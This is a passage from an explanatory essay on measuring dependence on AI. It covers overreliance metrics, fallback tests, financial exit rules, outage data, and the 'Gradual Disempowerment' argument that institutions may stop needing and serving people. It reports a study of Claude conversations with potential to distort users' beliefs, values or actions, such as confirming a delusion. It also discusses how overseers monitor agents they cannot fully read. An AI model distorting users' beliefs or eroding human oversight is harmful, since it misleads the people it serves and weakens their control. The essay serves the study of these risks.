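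The overreliance rate can fall even as a person ends up with more wrong answers. Suppose the AI made 50 mistakes in the example, and the person was right at first in 40 of those cases. She switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of them and was already wrong in the other 10, so she ended up with 22 wrong answers. A year later her skill has faded, and she is right at first in only 5 of 50 such cases. She switches in one of the five, so her overreliance rate has fallen from 30% to 20%, but she now ends up with 46 wrong answers. Researchers should therefore also report how often people are right before they see the AI's answer.

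Simpler measures have more obvious faults. Counting how often people agree with an AI system includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. The *switch fraction*, the share of answers that people change to match the AI's, avoids this. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. But neither measure shows whether the advice was good enough to justify relying on it.

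Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI improves, overreliance becomes harder to detect and more important to measure. They say that even if AI makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones will be more convincing, and people will still have to oversee AI for legal and social reasons.

Overreliance will probably become harder to measure as AI systems improve, if only because researchers will have fewer mistakes to study. If an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and the person would have been right in 80% of those, a researcher needs 500 cases to find 40 usable ones. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the researcher needs 50,000, and has to know the right answer to each. Overreliance won't necessarily do more harm, though. A person who accepts every mistake from the second system gets one answer in a thousand wrong, which may be far better than she could do alone.

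Researchers can make up for the shortage by planting mistakes, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. A bigger difficulty is that people rarely write down an answer before they open a chatbot. Asking them to do so makes them think first, which changes the behaviour under study. A chatbot's reply may also be only partly right, or the question may have no right answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version and whether people click on sources to check them. For open-ended tasks, they would call it overreliance when someone relied on the AI and did not get the result they wanted. This definition wrongly includes people who were just unlucky, such as a job applicant who follows excellent advice but loses to a stronger candidate.

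### Testing an organisation's fallback

An organisation can measure its dependence on an AI system more directly than a survey can, because it can switch the system off. The table lists four things it could record.

| Measure | What to record | Under beneficial adaptation | Under harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | Output without AI, divided by the least the organisation can accept | Near or above 100% for essential work | Well below 100% for essential work |
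| Time to restore service | Hours from losing the AI to acceptable service by any means | Shorter than clients can wait | Depends entirely on the supplier |
| Staff who can do the task | People who recently passed a test without AI | Enough to cover essential work | Too few, or all about to retire |
| Tested exit plan | Time, cost and lost work in a trial move | A trial that met the deadline | A plan nobody has tried |

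The first of these comes closest to the definition of dependence because it includes what the organisation needs. By this measure, Imran covers 67% of the work if his clients expect 15 reports a month, and Dana covers 100% if her office needs 7.

A test of working without AI will understate an organisation's dependence if staff know it will end on Friday. They can postpone hard tasks, as some of the Koreans who gave up language models for four days did. Managers may also put their best people on duty. A more accurate test would come without warning, last long enough for postponed work to fall due, and use randomly chosen staff. It would also have to switch off the AI inside other software, or people will use it without realising.

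The measured time to restore service depends on whether the supplier or the customer measures it. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI marked an outage as resolved at 12.15 pm Eastern Time. Duke University's IT office was still monitoring the service at 1.04 pm and closed its own incident at 2.33 pm, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). An organisation with a good fallback, however, could be working acceptably within minutes, while its supplier is still down.

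Suppliers usually report *availability*, the share of time their service works. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that the service through which software uses Claude was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, a level it calls substandard for business services. That leaves roughly 20 hours of disruption. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, put the totals for the 90 days to early September at 8 hours for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. These totals don't show how long each outage lasted, which is what customers most need to know. A single 20-hour outage could close a call centre, while twenty outages of an hour each may be a nuisance. Chu, Talluri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, study how eight AI services from three suppliers fail and recover, which is closer to what a customer needs when planning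 a fallback.

A simple count of capable staff also misleads, because people take holidays and fall ill. Suppose an office needs four people who can work without AI, and each is at work on 80% of days. If eight people can do the task, at least four are present on about 99% of days. If only five can, the figure is 74%. The office has lost three people and gone from being covered almost always to being short one day in four. (A falling count is no cause for alarm if nobody needs the task any more.)

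### Exit plans in finance

Financial regulators already require some of these tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers the computer services, including AI, that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy from outside suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave the supplier without interrupting its business, breaking regulations or harming its clients. The firm must write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data to another supplier or back in-house.

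The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service to the firm for an adequate transition period. The transition period can matter more than the plan, since Dana lost far fewer reports when she could keep her old system until the replacement was ready.

A bank's compliance figures could greatly overstate its readiness to leave its AI suppliers. Suppose it uses AI in 20 critical services and has an exit plan for each. It has tested eight of the plans, and six of those tests finished within the transition period. The bank can truthfully report that 100% of its critical services have exit plans, though it has shown that it could leave in time for only 30%. Even a successful test shows only that one bank can leave under normal conditions. If a supplier failed, hundreds of customers might apply to the same few alternatives at once.

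The Act mainly addresses supplier dependence. A bank that moves from one AI company to another has carried out its exit plan, even if none of its staff could assess a loan without AI.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, looks at the financial system as a whole. Its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption suggests indicators of how critical AI suppliers' services are to firms, how concentrated the suppliers are, and how easily firms could replace them. The board found that most regulators were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

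### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, it is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The index is also the probability that two customers, picked at random in proportion to how much they buy, use the same supplier. With a single supplier it would be 1.

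Now suppose the first two suppliers run their models in the same data centre. If that building loses power, they fail together, so for this purpose they are one supplier with 80%:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The sales figures haven't changed. To calculate the second number, a regulator would need to know where each supplier's computers are, and suppliers don't always disclose this. The second number is too high if the suppliers have spare capacity elsewhere.

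The index doesn't measure whether customers could switch suppliers. If the largest supplier fails and its customers all go to the other two, each of those must handle twice its normal load. If the shared data centre fails, the last supplier must handle five times its normal load, and may well fail too. A market with an index of 0.38 could therefore be more fragile than one with an index of 0.68 whose smallest supplier has plenty of spare capacity. A high index is also compatible with beneficial adaptation, if customers have chosen the best system and kept a way to leave.

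### The outages of 3 September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had outages on the same morning. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Company | Start | End | Length | Explanation |
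|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.23 am | 9.16 am | 2 h 53 min | Said it had found the cause |
| xAI | 6.30 am | 10.07 am | 3 h 37 min | Outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | 7.43 am | 9.15 am | 1 h 32 min | A "routing error" |

All three were down together for about an hour and a half. Gemini users also reported problems, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

A shared cause is plausible for two of the three. SpaceX, which runs the Memphis data centre, apologised to other companies that use its computers, without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in the same city. If the Memphis outage took Claude down, the case would resemble the example with the shared building, but neither company has confirmed that it did, and Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others.

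OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with that but could be a coincidence, and OpenAI has not linked its routing error to extra traffic. Despite early suspicions, a failure at a big cloud or network company does not seem to have caused the problems. ITPro reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services recorded no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, said it was working normally.

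How well a fallback would protect a customer depends on the cause of the outage. If Claude failed because of a problem in Memphis, a backup supplier with its own computers would help. If ChatGPT failed because too many users of other services switched to it as their backup, a second supplier protects a customer only as long as few others rely on the same backup.

### Counting disruption days

Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted 6 days of major disruption to AI services in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) explains the method. Ookla used problem reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot that Americans submitted to its website Downdetector. A day counts when a service gets more than ten times its median number of daily reports, and two services disrupted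 on the same day count as two days.

Claude accounts for 39 of the 51, and the method probably exaggerates its decline. Ookla calculated each median from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, and Claude had almost no reports until July 2025, which lowered its median. Suppose a service's median is 20 reports, so that a day needs more than 200 to count as a major disruption. While the service is small, an outage that quadruples reports from 20 to 80 doesn't count. Once it has three times as many users, the same outage produces 240 reports and counts.

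Excluding Claude, the count rose from at most 6 to 12. ChatGPT had only two such days in early 2026, although it had the biggest surge in the data, about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Its median was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests it had become more reliable.

Claude's 20 hours of disruption show that its problems in early 2026 were real. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, told Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because a fault at either the AI company or the cloud company beneath it can cut a customer off. But the number of outage reports doesn't show that people have become more dependent. Somebody who reports an outage has noticed it, but may have had no trouble working without AI for the next hour. Reports per user for each hour of downtime would at least remove the effects of user growth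 and reliability.

### Popularity and the missing comparison group

Like most figures about AI use, Ookla's count has the fault of rising when a product becomes popular. Hours of use, numbers of accounts and the share of code that AI writes have the same fault, and all of these figures would go up if AI were simply getting better. Ibrahim and colleagues' own count of reported incidents involving overreliance rose as more people used AI, while overreliance stayed a fairly steady share of all incidents.

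Among the ten Koreans who gave up language models, heavier users were not always more dependent. The content creator used language models more than 20 times a day but scored 16 for instrumental dependency, below the British average of 21. The English tutor used them 6 to 10 times a day and scored 26. In the larger British study, how often, where and how people used their model explained only about 16% of the variation in instrumental scores. That figure would probably be higher if the study had included people who hardly use AI.

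The researchers chose to leave out such people, but soon there may be few to include. Tests of skill erosion often need them as a comparison group. METR's second study of programmers has already had trouble because many were reluctant to give up AI, and a study of a whole society may have no comparison group.

People who still avoid AI can also be a misleading comparison group. For example, 100 analysts might write an average of 10 reports a month before any of them use AI. Eventually 95 of them adopt it. The five who don't are the most skilled and have always averaged 14. When tested without AI, the other 95 average 9.8, the same as before they adopted it. Comparing them with the five would wrongly suggest that using AI had reduced their unaided output by 4.2 reports a month.

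Employers can avoid this cheaply if they act before everyone has AI. They can test staff on a fixed set of tasks before introducing a new system, and keep the tasks so they can repeat the test later. They can also introduce the system to randomly chosen teams a few months apart, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. For newcomers like Leo, who have no earlier performance to compare with, a firm could randomly choose some to work without AI for their first six months. Testing all the newcomers without AI two years after they join, when they would all have used it for at least 18 months, would show whether the effect of the early practice had lasted.

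## Measuring human influence over institutions

People can lose influence over an institution without depending on AI themselves. Suppose an AI system makes all of a bank's lending decisions, and customers can no longer get anyone to reconsider a refusal. If the bank has staff who can assess loans by hand and a second AI supplier on standby, it would still pass tests of whether it could keep lending without that system.

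*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies. It focuses on how much institutions still need people, while most worries about dependence are about people's need for AI.

### The argument

Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
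2. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people's work, attention, taxes and consent.
3. AI could replace people in nearly all of these roles, whereas earlier machines took over only narrow tasks.
4. Competition pushes firms and governments to make the replacement.
5. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less to bargain with.
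6. The damage spreads, for example when a company uses its profits to influence the law.
7. People could therefore lose the ability to direct resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently, although nobody chose a step because it was harmful.

The most distinctive claim is that people have influence over institutions partly because institutions need them. A government that relies on income tax wants its citizens healthy and educated enough to earn. Soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on it. A destructive ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it even after it had no human followers.

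Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from *rentier states*, countries whose governments rely largely on oil or similar revenue. These governments need few taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can ignore everyone else. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

Norway shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. It was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Many countries will also be established democracies when AI revenue arrives. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and police, and a government with capable enough AI might not need people for those jobs.

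Sensible remedies for the effects of AI can further weaken people's influence over institutions. If AI puts many people out of work, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would be better off, but they would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In this invented example, people's income includes wages, dividends and benefits:

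| | Before AI | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income in the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's income | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| People's share | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Price of necessities | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Necessities people could buy | 90 | 200 | 50 |

The last two columns differ only in the price of necessities, which could rise if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because people would be more than twice as rich as before, and many might not mind it. The danger is that people with a fifth of the income would find it hard to stop prices from rising later.

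### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several indicators to detect such a change. Labour's share of income is the best documented of these. American workers received 53.0% of the value of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An index of the same series in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that the share was about 53.9% a year earlier and 56.5% in 2017.

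Revisions can be as large as the quarterly changes. In August, Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reported a second-quarter share of 52.9%. The bureau has since revised its data, and the index now implies about 53.4%.

The share was falling long before chatbots existed, and Daily Sabah points to weaker unions and to factories moving abroad. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It grew by 2.1% over the past year, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. (Growth in the latest quarter was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but a single quarter is weak evidence.)

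Income and influence can also change independently. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians in many countries court their votes. A firm could keep paying staff to approve whatever an AI system decided, which would keep labour's share of income high while leaving the staff with almost no influence.

### An AI share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. No official figure exists. Arora (2026), who directs the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, wrote in June that statistical agencies were still grappling with how to measure AI.

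The closest estimates measure spending on AI. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a calculation by Federal Reserve economists that this spending added about 0.73 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The spending includes data centres and power infrastructure, so a building boom would raise the estimate even if hardly anyone used what was built.

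A *satellite account*, which regroups official statistics around one part of the economy, would be more useful. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) report that the digital economy made up 10.0% of American GDP in 2022, according to one such account. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek proposes satellite accounts for AI and a new measure called AI GDP. The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of growth. PIIE (2026), the institute that published the proposal, reports that spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year, while the AI economy grew by over 2,000% a year, apparently after counting improvements in quality as extra output.

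Even a good account of the AI industry would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues care about. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that an AI system drafted with $2 of computing. The AI industry's share of that sale is 0.2%, although AI did most of the work. A larger share would not prove that people had lost influence either, because the client may have decided everything that mattered in the contract.

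### Culture, law and security

The other indicators have much weaker data:

| Indicator | Data in 2026 | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of widely consumed content made by people | No regular official series; partial counts, such as the 14.7% of preprints that one detector flagged | Better or worse detectors |
| Depth of relationships with AI | Surveys of use and small samples; 4% of people in the UK used AI daily for support or company | Loneliness, or better chatbots |
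| Complexity of legislation | Public texts, but no agreed index | New subjects, or efforts to close loopholes |
| AI's role in legal work | Scattered examples, no overall figure | Fees, court rules and the volume of cases |
| AI's role in security work | Mostly secret | Wars and military budgets |

Counts of content can mislead because most content has few readers. If a website publishes 900 AI-written articles with 10 readers each and 100 human-written articles with 1,000 readers each, AI wrote 90% of the articles, but those articles get only about 8% of the reads. A person who writes with AI may also have more influence over the result than someone who writes unaided to suit a recommendation algorithm.

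Deep attachment to an AI companion does not by itself reduce a person's influence over institutions. A widower who talks to one every evening can still vote and complain to his council. Attachment becomes a more worrying indicator if the companion, or the company behind it, also shapes what he believes about those institutions.

Complicated laws are harder for citizens to understand and challenge. But AI can explain laws to people who can't afford a lawyer, so citizens might gain influence even as laws get longer. They would then depend on AI to know their rights, much as they now depend on lawyers in court.

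*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes military systems that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose sequences of steps for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz point out that outsiders can't verify much about such systems. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable instrument exists for AI.

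The fact that a person approves each target does not show how much influence that person has. If the US military processes a thousand potential targets a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. With only two people, each target gets less than a minute. But a few officers with enough time and the authority to refuse could have more influence than the hundreds of people who once prepared the files.

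Nearly all of these indicators measure people's involvement, which is easier to count than influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly, by how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Researchers could record how often and how quickly policy changes after public opinion shifts, or how many people get a wrong decision reversed on appeal.

### Conversations that could disempower users

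*Who's in Charge?* provides some direct evidence from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. Losing a skill is not enough under this definition, so a navigator who forgets how to use the stars is not disempowered if GPS gives an accurate position.

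Claude itself rated each conversation for its potential to do this kind of harm:

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their values | 0.018% |

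Actual harms are probably more common than the last two rows indicate, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Even at the low rate in the first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases among them.

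The above-average ratings for potentially harmful conversations came from a separate set of conversations, which users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over that period, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

Claude's ratings may also be inaccurate. They fell within one level of human ratings in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if Claude wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the reported severe belief cases would be false alarms.

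Anthropic was studying its own product and had an obvious interest in a low rate. Two of the study's four authors worked there when they wrote it. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent test of that paper's argument either. Outside researchers have since analysed 750,000 Claude conversations, but according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic kept the raw data and reviewed every output.

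The study also can't show whether institutions respond to people. It suggests one possible link: teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflects their human members' values.

### Delegated and collaborative use

Anthropic's Economic Index divides conversations with Claude into *automation*, in which users hand over a task, and *augmentation*, in which they work on it with Claude. On Claude.ai, the consumer service, augmentation rose from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of their use was automation.

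The business figure has since become hard to interpret. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reported a sharp fall in automation in business use, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how the index classifies work.

People can delegate a task without handing over the decisions. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) scored how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translation scored among the lowest, although someone who asks Claude to translate a document has delegated the whole task. Creating websites scored much higher, because Claude has to choose among many possible designs.

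People left more to Claude's judgment in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in chat or Cowork, its agent for office work. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The 53% figure covers only Claude.ai, so it could stay steady even if people delegated more overall by moving work to agents.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and compared their answers with how they used Claude. Those who delegated more work to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their autonomy at work. But the sample left out infrequent users, only 12% of respondents were women, and people who like AI may be more willing to delegate work to it. The survey covered jobs, so it doesn't measure whether users expect more say over their government or bank.

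### Whether institutions will adjust in time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI will escape people's control. They argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that these change much more slowly than models improve. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. They take risks such as concentrated power seriously, but think societies can deal with them using mostly familiar policies.

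Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with slow change because it doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Slow change helps only if people notice the problem and still have enough influence to correct it. But over decades, courts, unions and voters would have many chances to correct it, and a firm that keeps people in charge may survive if its competitors adopt AI slowly.

Workplace evidence fits both views. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. That looks like gradual adjustment, but institutions could also come to need fewer people this way, without anyone losing a job.

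Anthropic is an example of much heavier use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees had begun to build tools for monitoring the agents, the kind of work Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If they read only a small part of it, whether they keep meaningful control depends on whether they choose the right part.

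### Keeping control without controlling AI

Another objection is that people don't need to control AI to control what they care about. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and to achieve them reliably. It requires people to be able to:

- set goals and change them
- see what is happening, decide what to do and act
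- cope with whatever gets in the way
- keep smaller goals in line with larger ones.

A town that wants clean water could let an AI system run its treatment plant. Residents would keep control if they could test the water, decide that it was not good enough and get the plant repaired. Few residents understand the plant's chemistry now, and they would not need to understand the AI's decisions either.

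This is a good reason not to treat every automated task as lost influence. But the town's control would be weaker if the same AI system ran the plant, tested the water and advised the council on repairs. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control even if AI doesn't gain it, because disruption alone may stop them from achieving their goals. Their definition supports part of Kulveit and colleagues' worry and gives researchers a better way to check it than counting human workers.

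### Laws and ownership

People may also keep influence after their labour has lost its value. Children and pensioners have legal rights although they don't work, and shareholders can direct a company without working for it. If people owned the AI companies and could vote for the governments that taxed those companies, they might not need jobs to keep their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that owning capital may not be enough when an economy changes quickly. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the entrepreneurs were also human. Laws could also spread ownership of AI much more widely than ownership of land, though shares without voting rights would give people income but no control.

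Laws have a similar weakness, because someone has to enforce them. Pensioners' rights are secure partly because judges and police officers expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems took over enforcement, those rights would depend more on whoever controlled the systems. A country could guard against this by keeping people in a few crucial posts, such as judge and military commander, even if AI did most other work.

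### What the next few years could show

Some observations would help to separate the two sides:

| What to observe | Would favour Kulveit and colleagues | Would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' response to public opinion | It weakens first where AI has replaced the most officials or taxpayers | It holds up even where labour's share of income falls |
| Rules that restrict a profitable use of AI | Legislatures pass them, but competition leads governments to drop or ignore them | Governments enforce them despite the cost |
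| Human approval of AI decisions | Officials approve nearly everything, including planted mistakes | Officials catch the mistakes and can reverse decisions |
| Spread of AI through organisations | Organisations remove people faster than they build oversight | Change takes years, and oversight grows with it |

Public agencies that adopt AI at different times would allow the fairest comparisons. Researchers could check whether people's appeals and complaints become less effective at early adopters than at agencies that have not yet adopted AI.

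A clear decline in human influence within five years would be strong evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, especially if it spread from agency to agency as they adopted AI. The absence of a decline in that time would be weaker evidence against the argument, because institutions would still need people for most of their work.
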